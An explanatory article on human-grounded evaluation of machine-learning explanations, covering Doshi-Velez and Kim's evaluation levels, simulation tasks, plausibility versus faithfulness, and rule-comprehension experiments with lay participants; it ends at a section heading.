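# Human-grounded evaluation of explanations: testing with lay people whether an explanation of an AI model is useful

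## What human-grounded evaluation is and how it differs from testing with experts

Human-grounded evaluation is a way of testing explanations of machine learning models. Researchers show an explanation to people who usually have no training in machine learning or the subject at hand, give them a short task that stands in for a real one, and measure how well they do. An explanation here is anything that conveys to a person why a model gave an output or how the model behaves in general, such as highlighted words, a heatmap over a photograph, a list of if-then rules or a paragraph of prose.

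Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) proposed the term "human-grounded evaluation" in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. They argued that people need explanations because developers often cannot specify everything they want from a system. Nobody can list every situation in which a self-driving car might fail, and a bank may want a fair loan classifier without being able to define fairness completely. When the specification is incomplete, a person can look at the system's reasons and judge whether they are sound. A machine that sorts letters by postal code needs no such check, because engineers understand the problem well and mistakes do little harm. On this view, an explanation has to help a person make this judgment, and experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

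*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021), a survey of ways to explain language-processing networks after training, uses the example of an imaginary classifier that labels one-line film reviews positive or negative. It labels "the year's best and most unpredictable comedy" positive with a probability of 0.91. A common kind of explanation highlights the words that counted most. This is a form of feature attribution, which scores each part of the input, whether word, pixel or column, by its importance to the output. One highlighting might mark "best" and another "comedy". Suppose most comedies in the training data happened to get good reviews, so the classifier learned to rely on the word "comedy" and give the adjectives little weight. The second highlighting would then be the accurate one, even though it looks odd.

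### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort tests into three levels. In application-grounded evaluation, the most demanding, the intended users do their real work with the explanation. For example, a review website might average the classifier's labels into a score for each film and employ editors to catch wrong labels before the score is published. An application-grounded test would show the highlights to only some of the editors, then count the wrong labels each group catches. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's own example, the best way to test a model that helps doctors diagnose a particular disease is to have doctors make diagnoses. They also ask for a tough baseline, which is explanations written by other people. The highlights are not yet very good if a colleague's note helps an editor more.

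Human-grounded evaluation still tests explanations with people, but gives them a simpler task. A researcher recruits a few hundred people online, shows them reviews with highlights and asks them to guess the classifier's label, leaving out the website, the editors and the film scores. Doshi-Velez and Kim want these experiments to "maintain the essence of the target application", and recommend them for general questions, such as which explanations people understand best under severe time pressure. An abstract task suits such questions because the researcher can hold other things constant, including how hard the task is.

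Functionally-grounded evaluation scores an explanation with a formula instead of testing it with people. The formula could count the highlighted words, on the theory that people follow short explanations more easily. "Best" and "comedy" would then score the same, since each is one word. Doshi-Velez and Kim think such formulas are most appropriate once experiments with people have validated them. They also accept them for methods that are still immature, or where an experiment on people would be unethical.

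The two levels that involve people compare as follows.

| | Human-grounded | Application-grounded |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Usually lay people, often from an online recruitment site | The intended users, often experts |
| Task | A short stand-in for the real one | The real task, or a close part of it |
| Time to a result | Short: each answer is right or wrong on the spot | Long where the outcome of the work takes time to appear |
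| Cost | Lower | Higher, since experts' time is expensive |
| Pool of participants | Large | Small |
| Strength of conclusion | Supports general claims about an explanation; the step to real use needs evidence of its own | Strong evidence for the application in question |

Human-grounded tests take much less time than application-grounded ones. Madsen and colleagues mention hospital survival rates and grades in a homework system as outcomes for application-grounded tests, and both can take months to come in. A participant can make a guess about a film review in seconds, and it can be marked immediately. Madsen and colleagues add that researchers in language processing rarely run application-grounded tests, because each one takes a long time and fits only one application. Even human-grounded tests take enough effort that many researchers replace the participant with a simulated user, which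 Madsen and colleagues expect to give over-optimistic results. Doshi-Velez and Kim argue in general terms, without figures, that human-grounded tests also save money, because lay participants need no expert's fee and the same budget pays for more of them.

The cheaper test, with lay people, is less direct. If editors catch more wrong labels when they see highlights, that result alone shows that the highlights help editors. If web recruits guess more labels correctly with highlights, researchers still have to show that guessing labels is related to catching wrong ones. Doshi-Velez and Kim list as an open problem which features of the real task the simplified one must preserve, and experiments have since found cases where the two tasks give different results.

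Doshi-Velez and Kim offer some hypotheses about what makes tasks need similar explanations. One is the time a user has. A nurse trying to avoid a medication error at the bedside and a moderator looking at an abusive post both decide quickly about a single case, and may need similar explanations. A biologist exploring a large dataset may have days, so a ten-second online task is presumably a better stand-in for the nurse and the moderator than for the biologist. Another is whether the user wants the reason for one decision or a picture of the whole model. A third is the user's expertise. Experts group facts into larger units (a clinician may think of autism and ADHD together, as developmental conditions), and Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that experts may prefer a larger, more sophisticated model that confirms what they already know over a small and opaque one. Lay participants have no such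 knowledge to confirm, so an experiment without experts could favour the short explanation in a setting where the long one would serve better.

Doshi-Velez and Kim also describe how the levels of evaluation might work together in the long run. They imagine a large grid with real-world tasks as rows and explanation methods as columns, where each cell records how well people performed that task with that method. Statistical methods could then use the full grid to find the few factors that make some tasks similar in the explanations they require, much as a shop predicts one customer's purchases from those of similar customers. Filling the whole grid would be very expensive because each cell requires an experiment in a real application. Human-grounded experiments are the affordable way to test guesses about these factors one at a time.

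### Who takes part and which task

"Lay people on a simplified task" combines two decisions that a researcher can make separately, who takes part and what task they do. Students who use a homework-hint system are lay people, but they are also the people the system is for. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore count a test of such a system as application-grounded when it measures how students do on a later exam. In the film example, the equivalent test would have ordinary visitors to the website use the highlights to decide what to watch that evening.

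Studies that give experts a simplified task are harder to classify. Doshi-Velez and Kim count studies in which experts do "a simpler or partial task" as application-grounded evaluation, and they allow the simpler task because a shorter session attracts more willing experts. But their closing recommendations describe an experiment "with a closely-related task" as human-grounded, which blurs the distinction. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (Pinto and Paquette, 2024), which is about models for education, draws the line differently. Its examples of human-grounded evaluation include a study in which university-level educators picked the explanations they trusted most, even though these participants were professionals and the system concerned their own field.

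| | Simplified task | Real task |
|---|---|---|
| Lay people | Web recruits guess the film classifier's label: human-grounded | Students work with homework hints and later sit an exam: application-grounded |
| Experts | Doctors do a shortened part of a diagnosis: application-grounded for Doshi-Velez and Kim. Educators pick the explanation they trust most: human-grounded for Pinto and Paquette | Doctors diagnose patients: application-grounded |

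One can reconcile the two entries in the lower left cell by asking how much of the real task remains after it is simplified. A shortened diagnosis is still a diagnosis, but choosing between two explanations is not teaching. Many cases between these are open to dispute, so readers learn less from a label such as "human-grounded" than from knowing who the participants were and what they had to do.

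### Three formats for a simplified task

Doshi-Velez and Kim propose three kinds of question for human-grounded tests. The simplest is the binary forced choice, in which participants see two explanations and choose the one of higher quality. For the film classifier, a question might read, "The classifier labelled this review positive. Version A highlights 'best' and version B highlights 'comedy'. Which is the better explanation?" Researchers count votes without marking answers right or wrong, and "best" would probably win even though the classifier relies on "comedy".

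In forward simulation, participants receive an explanation and an input and have to predict the model's output. For example, they might study a few reviews in which "comedy" is repeatedly highlighted, and then predict which label the classifier will give to "a loud, joyless comedy". The correct answer is "positive", even though the reviewer clearly hated the film, because Doshi-Velez and Kim specify that participants must predict the model's output whether or not it is right. A participant who had seen only "best" highlighted would have no reason to expect this mistake.

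In counterfactual simulation, participants see the explanation, the input and the output, and say what would have to change in the input for the output to change. For example, they are told that the classifier labelled "a loud, joyless comedy" positive and are asked to replace one word so that it outputs "negative". A participant who has understood the highlights would replace "comedy" with "drama", while one who goes by ordinary reading would replace "joyless" with a harsher word, which would not change the label. The researcher can check either answer by running the edited review through the classifier. In a common variant, the researcher makes the edit and the participant predicts the new output.

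Pinto and Paquette describe what each format measures. A forced choice roughly measures whether an explanation matches people's intuitions, but it does not test whether they understood it or whether it is true of the model. Both kinds of simulation test understanding and accuracy together, because participants will predict badly if they misread a good explanation or correctly read a false one.

Their own questionnaire applies such a test to a real model, a neural network that detects students who "game the system" by exploiting a tutoring program to get answers without learning. The model's input is a grid of 24 features over five consecutive student actions, and its explanation is a set of smaller grids showing the patterns it has learned to associate with gaming. In the forward task, participants decide whether the model would flag a new grid and, if so, which pattern the grid matches.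 In the counterfactual task, they pick from a list the one change that would alter the model's prediction, such as adding feature 7 to the second action. They also rate their confidence in each answer.

Pinto and Paquette point out a weakness in this design. A participant can get everything right by matching blue squares to green squares, without knowing what the features stand for or even that the model is about students. High accuracy shows that people can operate the explanation, but not that a teacher could do anything with it. Application-grounded tests address that question.

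Researchers also use formats outside the original three. Madsen and colleagues describe an experiment by the inventors of LIME, an attribution method that approximates a complicated model with a simple one near a single input. Non-experts saw explanations from two classifiers, one trained on a biased dataset and the other on a cleaned-up one, and had to say which classifier was better. This resembles a forced choice, except that participants judge the models instead of the explanations, and one of the two answers is wrong. In the film example, the explanation would have been useful if participants rejected the classifier after repeatedly seeing "comedy" highlighted.

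An early test of this kind predates the taxonomy. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Jonathan Chang and colleagues (2009) studied topic models, which sort the vocabulary of a large collection of documents into groups of words that tend to occur together. Modellers hope that each group has a theme. To test this, Chang and colleagues added an unrelated word to the leading words of a group and asked people to find the intruder. Almost anyone can spot "mortgage" in "actor, scene, plot, director, screen, mortgage". If the group has no theme, people can only guess, so the share of correct picks measures whether the group means anything to them. The main result was that models that did better on the standard statistical measure, the probability a model assigns to documents it has not seen, sometimes produced groups that made less sense to people. Doshi-Velez and Kim class the intruder test as a form of forward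 simulation, since the participant has to tell the model's true output from a corrupted one.

### Simulatability, comprehensibility, plausibility

Madsen and colleagues write that human-grounded evaluation is also called simulatability, citing Zachary Lipton (2018), and comprehensibility, citing Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Marko Bohanec (2018). The terms are not quite synonyms, because human-grounded evaluation is a procedure, while simulatability and comprehensibility are qualities that a model or an explanation might have.

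Lipton's sense of simulatability is also narrower than the current one. *Interpretability in ML*, a forum post that summarises his paper, describes it as whether a human can walk through the model's steps. This is a property of the model itself, and one can judge it before training. A person could work through a table of fifty words and their scores with a pencil, but not through a network with millions of weights. In experiments, the word now means how well a person can predict a model's outputs, usually with the help of an explanation. A network that nobody could calculate by hand may still be simulatable in this sense if it comes with a good explanation.

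Comprehensibility is how well a person can understand and apply an explanation or a learned rule. *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2021) lists it as one of four aspects of interpretability, along with faithfulness, stability and trustworthiness, and connects it with how well a person can understand how a model works. Pinto and Paquette treat the word as equivalent to "intelligibility", the term human-computer interaction researchers prefer.

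The 2021 survey's pair of names does not include plausibility. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to humans, and credit the distinction between plausible and faithful explanations to work from 2017 and 2019. According to *ALMANACS* (2023), a benchmark for explanations of language models, plausibility tests often score how closely an explanation resembles the ones people give.

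Madsen's later papers treat an explanation's power to convince as a risk, not as another name for human-grounded evaluation. In *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) warn that false but convincing explanations give people unsupported confidence in AI. In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) distinguish plausibility from simulatability, and cite an experiment in which the explanations that convinced people were no better than others at helping them predict the model.

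Two surveys of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots, mix up plausibility and simulatability. *The Science of Evaluating Foundation Models* (2025) and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) both discuss counterfactual simulatability, a measure of how well people predict a model's behaviour on altered inputs, under the heading of plausibility. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), who introduced the measure in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, list plausibility, faithfulness and simulatability as three separate metrics. The confusion is understandable, because *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* defines plausibility broadly enough to include understandability as well as persuasiveness, and almost any evaluation involving people fits that definition.

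The 2021 survey slightly blurs the same distinction, though it does not use the word "plausibility". As evidence that the attribution method SHAP is human-grounded, Madsen and colleagues cite an experiment in which its inventors asked people to assign importance scores by hand and then correlated these with SHAP's scores. Participants did not have to predict anything, so the experiment effectively tested plausibility.

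In the film classifier example, tests of plausibility, comprehensibility and simulatability rank the same two explanations differently. In a plausibility test, people judge whether the highlighting looks like a good reason for a positive label, and "best" easily scores higher. In a comprehensibility test, they say what the highlighting means, namely that the marked word counted most, and apply it to the case in front of them. Both versions should do equally well, since each marks a single familiar word. In a simulatability test, they predict the label of "a loud, joyless comedy". People who saw "comedy" highlighted will get it right and people who saw "best" highlighted will get it wrong. This reverses the plausibility ranking, so a researcher who ran only the plausibility test would recommend the misleading explanation.

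*Calibrating Trust of Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems with Decompositional Probes* (2022) also supports simulation tests, describing them as one of the very few human-grounded methods that examine understanding rather than preference. Pinto and Paquette view plausibility more favourably, as a precondition of understanding, since people struggle to make sense of a reason that seems absurd to them. They also note that an accurate but implausible explanation may be evidence of a fault in the model. For example, the highlighted "comedy" looks wrong because the classifier has learned something silly.

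### Faithfulness as the contrast

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does. In the example, "comedy" is faithful and "best" is not. A researcher can establish this without asking anyone's opinion, by deleting each word in turn and watching the classifier's output. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that confusing faithfulness with plausibility is dangerous, and that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind when it has legal consequences. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, raise the same worry about language models that explain themselves. They suspect that demand for user-friendly interfaces is pushing developers towards explanations that sound good but may be less accurate.

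The literature is less settled on how faithfulness relates to simulation tests. Pinto and Paquette call forward simulation a very direct measurement of faithfulness, because people could not predict well from a false explanation. Chen and colleagues describe simulatability as a special case of faithfulness in which a human makes the prediction. A faithful explanation can therefore still fail the test. For example, a printout of every weight in the network is perfectly accurate but doesn't help anyone. People can also succeed without using the explanation, because, as Madsen and colleagues observe, they can fall back on their knowledge of the world. Most people will predict "positive" for "a wonderful film" whatever the highlights show, and they will usually be right. A high score therefore means little unless we know how well people predict without the explanation.

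Madsen and colleagues' survey equates functionally-grounded evaluation with faithfulness, but Doshi-Velez and Kim used the term more broadly, for any formal stand-in for the quality of an explanation. Counting the words an explanation highlights is functionally-grounded in their sense, even though the count doesn't show whether those words are the right ones.

The survey argues that an explanation must lose some faithfulness to the model for people to understand it. People want an explanation to select one or two causes out of very many, but a network's output typically depends a little on everything in the input. An explanation that people can use will therefore leave most of the causes out. Madsen and colleagues conclude that researchers should test both whether an explanation is faithful and whether people understand it.

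### How often researchers test with people

Most papers on explanations involve no human testing of any kind. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched Scopus, a large database of academic publications, for titles and abstracts that mention explainable or interpretable AI and similar terms. They found 18,254 papers, which a second search narrowed to 253 whose title or abstract also suggested that people had taken part in an evaluation. Three readers scored each of the 253. They set aside 16 as off topic, found no human evaluation in 109, and found one in 128, or 0.7% of the original 18,254.

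The figure is probably too low. The second search required a word such as "human" or "user" right before one such as "experiment", "test", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". "Study" was not on the list, so the search excluded any paper whose abstract reported "a user study" but used none of the listed pairs, before anyone read it. Suh and colleagues reply to such doubts that even a tenfold error would bring the share to only 7%. Two of the smaller surveys they cite found higher shares. One found that about one in five of 300 papers from leading conferences had evaluated with actual users, and the other found user testing in 8 of 25 papers on explaining reinforcement learning. A third found none in 23 papers from a 2017 workshop. The true share depends heavily on which papers one counts, but in every one of these samples most papers reported no user testing.

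The 128 include tests with experts as well as with lay people, and many are weak. Thirteen do not report how many people took part. Many recruited college students to judge tools meant for pilots, doctors or security analysts, and some others relied on two or three domain experts. Often participants only had to say whether or not they found the method explainable, or choose between it and an alternative with obvious errors.

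## Which rules lay people can follow: the alien recipe and medicine experiments

If-then rules are among the plainest explanations of a machine learning system, but people may be unable to follow thousands of them. *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) reports six experiments on what makes such rules hard to use. Doshi-Velez and Kim were on the team, and the experiments closely follow their advice on human-grounded evaluation.

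Knowing which rules people can follow helps in designing algorithms that learn rules from data. Such an algorithm can include a regularizer, a penalty that makes it prefer simpler rules, but simpler rules may fit the data less well. A method by Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec (2016) penalises the number of rules, their length and the overlap between them. If one kind of complexity hardly affects how easily people follow the rules, penalising it may reduce accuracy with little benefit to readers.

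### Rules about aliens

Lage and colleagues studied decision sets, which are collections of independent if-then rules. The reader looks for a rule whose condition fits the case and reads off the result. A small set in the style of the experiments might look like this:

- raining and grumpy → dairy or fruit
- weekend or laughing → spices, or vegetables and grains

Suppose an alien is laughing in the rain on a weekday. The top rule does not apply, because the alien isn't grumpy. The bottom rule applies, so the alien will be happy with spices, or with a meal of vegetables and grains.

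In the recipe experiments, participants read that a machine learning system had studied a group of aliens and worked out what each one liked to eat in various situations. In the medicine experiments, the system had worked out which drugs treated each alien's symptoms. The two domains had the same logical structure and differed only in wording. Lage and colleagues wanted the stakes to feel higher in the medicine experiments, because a wrong drug could be fatal rather than just unpleasant like a bad meal.

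The experiments used aliens because nobody knows anything about them. With human patients, a nurse might do better than an accountant because of what she already knows about medicine. Each question also concerned a new alien, so participants had no reason to apply what they had learned about the last one. A dictionary on the screen listed which foods counted as grains and which drugs as antibiotics. The invented drugs began with the same letter as their class (Aerove, Adenon and Athoxin were antibiotics), to make them about as easy to handle as familiar foods. These choices prevent participants from guessing based on general knowledge, a problem Madsen and colleagues warned about.

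### Three tasks, three variations, three measures

Participants did three tasks with the rules in view. In the simulation task, they ticked the kinds of food or drug that would suit the alien. In the verification task, they saw a recommendation, such as rice and carrots, and decided whether it would satisfy the alien. For the laughing alien above, it would. In the counterfactual task, the researchers changed one observation and participants decided whether the alien's satisfaction would change. If "grumpy" replaces "laughing", the rule about dairy and fruit applies instead, and rice and carrots no longer satisfy the alien.

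One pair of experiments, covering both domains, varied the length of the rule sets, which had 2, 5 or 10 lines, with 2 or 5 terms in each result. Another pair varied the number of newly defined concepts, which are groups of conditions that recur in the rules. In an example from an earlier round of the research, an alien that is coughing or checking the news counts as "windy". The rules can define "windy" on its own line and then use the name, or write out "coughing or checking the news" each time. Both versions contained 1, 3 or 5 concepts. Lage and colleagues call these concepts cognitive chunks, after the psychological finding that people remember more when they can group items into meaningful units. The last pair varied repetition, with the relevant conditions appearing 2, 3, 4 or 5 times in the set.

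For each question, the researchers recorded the response time, whether the answer was right, and a difficulty rating from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very hard). Participants gave the rating before learning whether they were correct. The researchers told them to put accuracy first and speed second, and analyzed response times only for correct answers.

Lage and colleagues recruited 900 workers, 150 per experiment, on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They paid $3 for a session that took 19 minutes on average. After a tutorial, each worker answered three practice questions, one per task, and anyone who made a mistake got a second set of three. The researchers dropped everyone who got neither set fully right, and six more who spent over five minutes on a single question. That left 52 to 70 people in each experiment, 367 in total.

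### What slowed people down

New concepts slowed people down the most, adding about 6 seconds each to the time they took to answer. Each extra line added about 1 second. Going from one concept to five therefore added more than 20 seconds, while going from two lines to ten added less than 10.

*How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) reports an earlier round of much the same six experiments, with 600 Mechanical Turk workers and only the verification task. The table compares the estimated changes in response time, in seconds, from both rounds. An asterisk marks effects that stay significant after a strict correction for the number of tests.

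| Change to the rules | Recipes, Lage and colleagues | Medicine, Lage and colleagues | Recipes, Narayanan and colleagues | Medicine, Narayanan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.0 | +1.2* | +3.8* | +3.3* |
| One more term in each result | +1.6 | +2.4* | +1.3 | +1.7 |
| One more concept | +5.9* | +6.0* | +8.4* | +4.6* |
| Concepts written out, not named | −7.9* | −13.0* | −15.3* | −11.8* |
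| One more repetition of the conditions | +0.9 | +1.9 | +2.4* | +2.1 |

In the 2019 round, length had a clearly significant effect in only one domain. In the paper's text that domain is recipes, but the published figures point to medicine.

Participants answered 8 to 13 seconds faster when each concept was written out in full than when it was given a name, although the researchers had expected names to help. Each named concept adds a line to the rules, but at a second per line and three concepts on average, the extra lines account for only about 3 seconds of the difference. Lage and colleagues suggest that definitions make the rules harder to scan, or that people would rather find the answer in one long line than in two short ones.

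In the 2019 study, repeating conditions in the rules had no significant effect on how long people took, and none of the variations had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues attribute the lack of effect on accuracy to their instructions, because people who want to be right spend longer on hard rules. In pilot studies with a time limit, accuracy fell sharply.

The task did affect accuracy. In the length experiments, the odds of a correct answer on the counterfactual task were about a quarter (medicine) and a fifth (recipes) of the odds on the simulation task, even though the counterfactual question was yes-or-no and a guesser would get it right half the time. Participants also rated the counterfactual task about one point harder than simulation on the five-point scale.

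The trends held in both domains. Lage and colleagues counted 21 effects of complexity or task that were significant in at least one domain. For 19 of these, the entire confidence interval was in the same direction in both domains. The direction of the other two was unclear in one domain.

The two rounds agree less well on the weaker effects. In 2018, repetition significantly slowed people in the recipe domain, and in the medicine domain longer sets significantly lowered accuracy while extra concepts raised it. Each extra line also slowed people about three times as much as in the later round. The findings that repetition doesn't matter and that complexity doesn't affect accuracy are therefore much less certain than the finding that new concepts slow people down, which appeared in all four columns. The older findings are still used as design advice. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable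 AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites the 2018 round when it lists repetition among the things that hurt response times, and gives that round's sample as 100 people, the number in each experiment.

### Who was left after the practice questions

Most of the recruits failed the practice questions and were excluded. Together with the six slow workers, they made up about 59% of recruits. The 2018 round lost only about a quarter, probably largely because its workers did one task instead of three and never had to pass a counterfactual question.

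Lage and colleagues give two reasons for the screening. Their technical report, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), describes many of the people removed as rushing through to get paid. If they were, removing them did little harm to the results. The conference paper adds that the screen selected people who already had some skill with logical structures, and that the tasks were probably hard for lay people because the researchers had designed them with experts in mind. If so, the experiments describe a minority of lay people who could follow such rules after a short tutorial. The data cannot show which explanation is right, because careless and confused workers fail the practice questions in the same way.

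The screening also makes the flat accuracy results harder to interpret. It removed the people most likely to make mistakes, who may also be the ones who do much worse with ten lines than with two. Some guessers will still have passed. If the practice questions were balanced between yes and no like the real ones, a worker who could do simulation but guessed the other two answers had about a 44% chance of passing at least one of the two sets. The remaining group was young and educated: 61% were under 35, more than 60% had a degree, and nearly all were in the United States or Canada.

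Studies still often exclude many participants. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, compared rules with numerical weights on Prolific, another recruitment site, and kept 340 people after excluding 300 with what they call a straightforward comprehension screening. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, checked whether such exclusions change the results of an experiment on written explanations of charts. Dropping everyone who failed any attention check would have removed 41.4% of their 128 participants and barely changed the findings. That is mildly reassuring, but their checks tested attention and their outcomes were ratings of understanding and trust. Screening for logical skill could easily have a larger effect in an experiment that measures logical skill.

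Researchers can also teach people until they pass. This loses fewer willing but slow learners, though a persistent guesser can pass by eliminating wrong answers. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), an experiment on how mock jurors assign fault for harm done by AI, participants could retry the comprehension questions as often as they liked and learned after each attempt which answers were wrong. Even so, 94 of the 312 people who opened the survey gave up.

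A newer worry is that participants have a chatbot answer the practice questions. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with their study records and found that workers had used ChatGPT's help in 1% of 712,930 submissions. About half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or other fixed answers, the format of a typical comprehension screen. Prolific's optional detector of AI-written text does not cover this format. At 1%, chatbot use is a much smaller threat to an experiment like Lage and colleagues' than the loss of half the sample.

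### Whether ratings can replace timing

Difficulty ratings mostly followed response times. Rules with more lines, terms and concepts took longer and were rated harder. Lage and colleagues suggest that researchers might therefore just ask people how hard an explanation is, which is simpler than timing a controlled task.

They also point out that Mechanical Turk pays by the job, so faster workers earn more per hour. A worker who finished in the average 19 minutes earned about $9 an hour, and one who finished in 15 earned $12. People may give a set of rules a bad rating because working through it slowly cuts their hourly pay. The payment scheme would then partly explain why ratings and times agree.

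Later studies suggest that people prefer simplicity even when they are not paid per task. In *Unpacking Interpretability*, Pegler, Jäkel and colleagues (2026) paid participants £9 an hour, set no time limit and asked which of two equally good ways of packing items into bins was easier to understand. Participants reliably preferred orderly solutions with simple contents, but only one of the three properties tested reliably predicted how quickly they chose. This evidence is indirect, because choosing between two solutions differs from working through a rule, but it is a reason to keep measuring time as well as opinion.

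Ratings can also differ when basic understanding barely does. In *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026), participants read four forms of a model for loan or fraud decisions. Whatever the form, they correctly identified the effect of a stated condition in 92% to 100% of answers, yet they found some forms easier than others. Staff in finance and risk most often preferred a rule giving the direction of each effect (57% of choices), while AI researchers most often preferred rules that add up points (72%). Lay people's ratings may not predict either group's choice.

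### Whether concepts are really worse than length

Lage and colleagues rank new concepts as the most demanding kind of complexity, then length, then repetition. This ranking comes partly from how they built the questions. Each added concept required another step of reasoning, because participants had to work through every concept in a set to reach the answer, while added lines were mainly more text to search, most of which they could skim. The researchers also wrote only one decision set for each combination of settings and reused it with the words shuffled, so an oddity in one set could affect the result for its whole condition.

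The concepts were also arbitrary. "Windy", for example, meant that the alien was coughing or checking the news, so a reader had to look up the definition every time. Lage and colleagues ask whether familiar concepts would give different results, and *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) suggests they would. Its 1,250 participants saw a feed of political posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms, with no explanation, and predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher. They predicted even algorithms built on large language models well when the ranking matched a single familiar idea that they and the algorithm applied in the same way. They did little better than chance on some very simple algorithms that ranked posts on a basis people would not think of, such as word counts. This suggests that a concept is easier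 to use when the reader already knows it.

There is better evidence that people dislike longer explanations, at least when the explanations are all fairly short. In *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (2025), 130 Prolific participants compared short and long reasons for the timing of a meeting. They preferred the shorter ones, and more strongly when the difference in length was larger. For explanations of image models, *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) cites an experiment by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which people were most accurate with at most eight concepts per explanation. Bin Rawshan and colleagues found no significant effect of complexity, but they tested a narrow range, with decision trees two or three levels deep and sets of three or six weights.

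The experiment by Bin Rawshan and colleagues gives stronger reason to doubt another of Lage and colleagues' suggestions, that researchers could save money by running only the simulation task because complexity had similar effects in all three tasks. With data on mushrooms, people who saw rules predicted the model's output better than people who saw weights (78.7% against 65.6%), but the two groups did not differ significantly in the counterfactual task, where they had to change a mushroom's features to alter the output. A researcher who had tested only prediction would have picked rules and expected an advantage that the counterfactual task did not show. Bin Rawshan and colleagues also hid the explanation in some trials. Accuracy with the mushroom rules then fell to 63.9%, while people who had learned weights did about as well as before. Lage and colleagues' participants always had the rules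 in front of them, so their results may not apply when people have to remember the rules.

Designers of rule-learning algorithms have made little use of the ranking. The complexity measure in *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects* (2025) adds up the lengths of the rules and has no term for new concepts. The method in *Learning High Coverage Discriminative Parsimonious Rulesets* (2026) limits the number of rules and their overlap, and *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation metrics, still counts low overlap as a sign of interpretability. Limiting overlap can still make sense, because two rules can cover the same case and give different answers, which leaves the reader with no answer. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) treats such conflicts as a reason to doubt the common belief that decision sets are easy to interpret.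 Lage and colleagues varied a different kind of overlap, how often the same conditions appear in different rules, and its small effect on reading time does not justify allowing rules to contradict each other.

### Rules without a model

Lage and colleagues wrote all the rules by hand, without a machine learning model. This gave them exact control over length, concepts and repetition, but it also means that the experiments cannot test whether an explanation is faithful to a model. Bin Rawshan and colleagues used a neural network and chose test cases so that the explanation agreed with it 90% of the time, which means that someone who followed the explanation perfectly would have been wrong about the network in one case out of ten.

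The alien setting has a similar drawback. Removing prior knowledge let the researchers measure cleanly how well people follow rules, but people need that knowledge to judge whether a rule is sound. As an example of why people need models they can read, Lage and colleagues describe a system that had learned to treat asthma as a sign of lower risk in pneumonia patients. Asthmatics in the data had survived more often because doctors treated them more aggressively. A doctor reading that rule can see that something is wrong, because doctors know that asthma is dangerous. Participants have no such knowledge about what grumpy aliens eat, so they can't notice a mistake in a rule about it. Lage and colleagues leave it to future work to connect their tasks with finding errors and deciding whether to trust a model.

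## Whether people can apply rules a machine has learned: the logic program experiments

Lage and colleagues wrote their alien rules by hand. Researchers in inductive logic programming, a branch of machine learning whose systems output readable if-then rules, have tested people on rules that a machine learned from examples. They measure comprehensibility, which they define by what people can do after reading the rules.

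### Michie's demand

The idea goes back to 1988, when the AI researcher Donald Michie distinguished three grades of machine learning, as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recounts. A weak learner predicts better as it gets more data. A strong learner also expresses what it has learned in explicit symbols, such as rules. An ultra-strong learner also teaches those rules to a person, who must then do better than someone who has only studied the training data.

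*Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement* (Michie and Hayes-Michie, 1988) describes a database that gives the best move in every chess position with king and two bishops against king and queen, about a hundred million positions in all. Michie and Hayes-Michie sent thirteen grandmasters a long winning line from it and asked them to divide the play into phases. Only three responded, apparently because the complexity had awed the rest, and all three asked for their comments to stay private. Michie and Hayes-Michie wanted software that could find concepts in such a database and teach them to human experts. They also thought it dangerous to automate jobs like air-traffic control with rules that people cannot interpret.

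### The definition

Stephen Muggleton, Ute Schmid and colleagues turned this demand into a measurement in 2018, taking school reading tests as their model. They define the comprehensibility of a program P for a population S as the mean accuracy with which people from S, after studying P briefly and without seeing it again, can use it to classify new cases drawn at random. For n people,

C(S, P) = (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ) / n

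where aᵢ is the share of new cases that person i gets right. Inspection time, T(S, P), is the mean time people spend studying P before they apply it.

Suppose three people study a learned rule for 40, 50 and 90 seconds, put it away and classify ten new cases each. They get 9, 8 and 7 right. Comprehensibility is then (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7) / 3 = 0.8, and mean inspection time is 60 seconds. Testing whether the machine is an ultra-strong learner requires another group that studies only the examples the machine learned from. If that group averages 0.55, the rule has added 0.25. If it also averages 0.8, people can understand and apply the rule but do no better with it than with the examples alone.

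Unlike forward simulation, this comparison scores both groups against the truth rather than the model's output. Someone who has learned from the film classifier that comedies are positive will label "a loud, joyless comedy" positive, which is correct in forward simulation but wrong here. A machine therefore passes Michie's test only if its rules are correct as well as readable. The explanation is faithful as long as people read the program itself, since the program is the model, but it may not be once someone translates the program into prose.

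### Family relations and invented concepts

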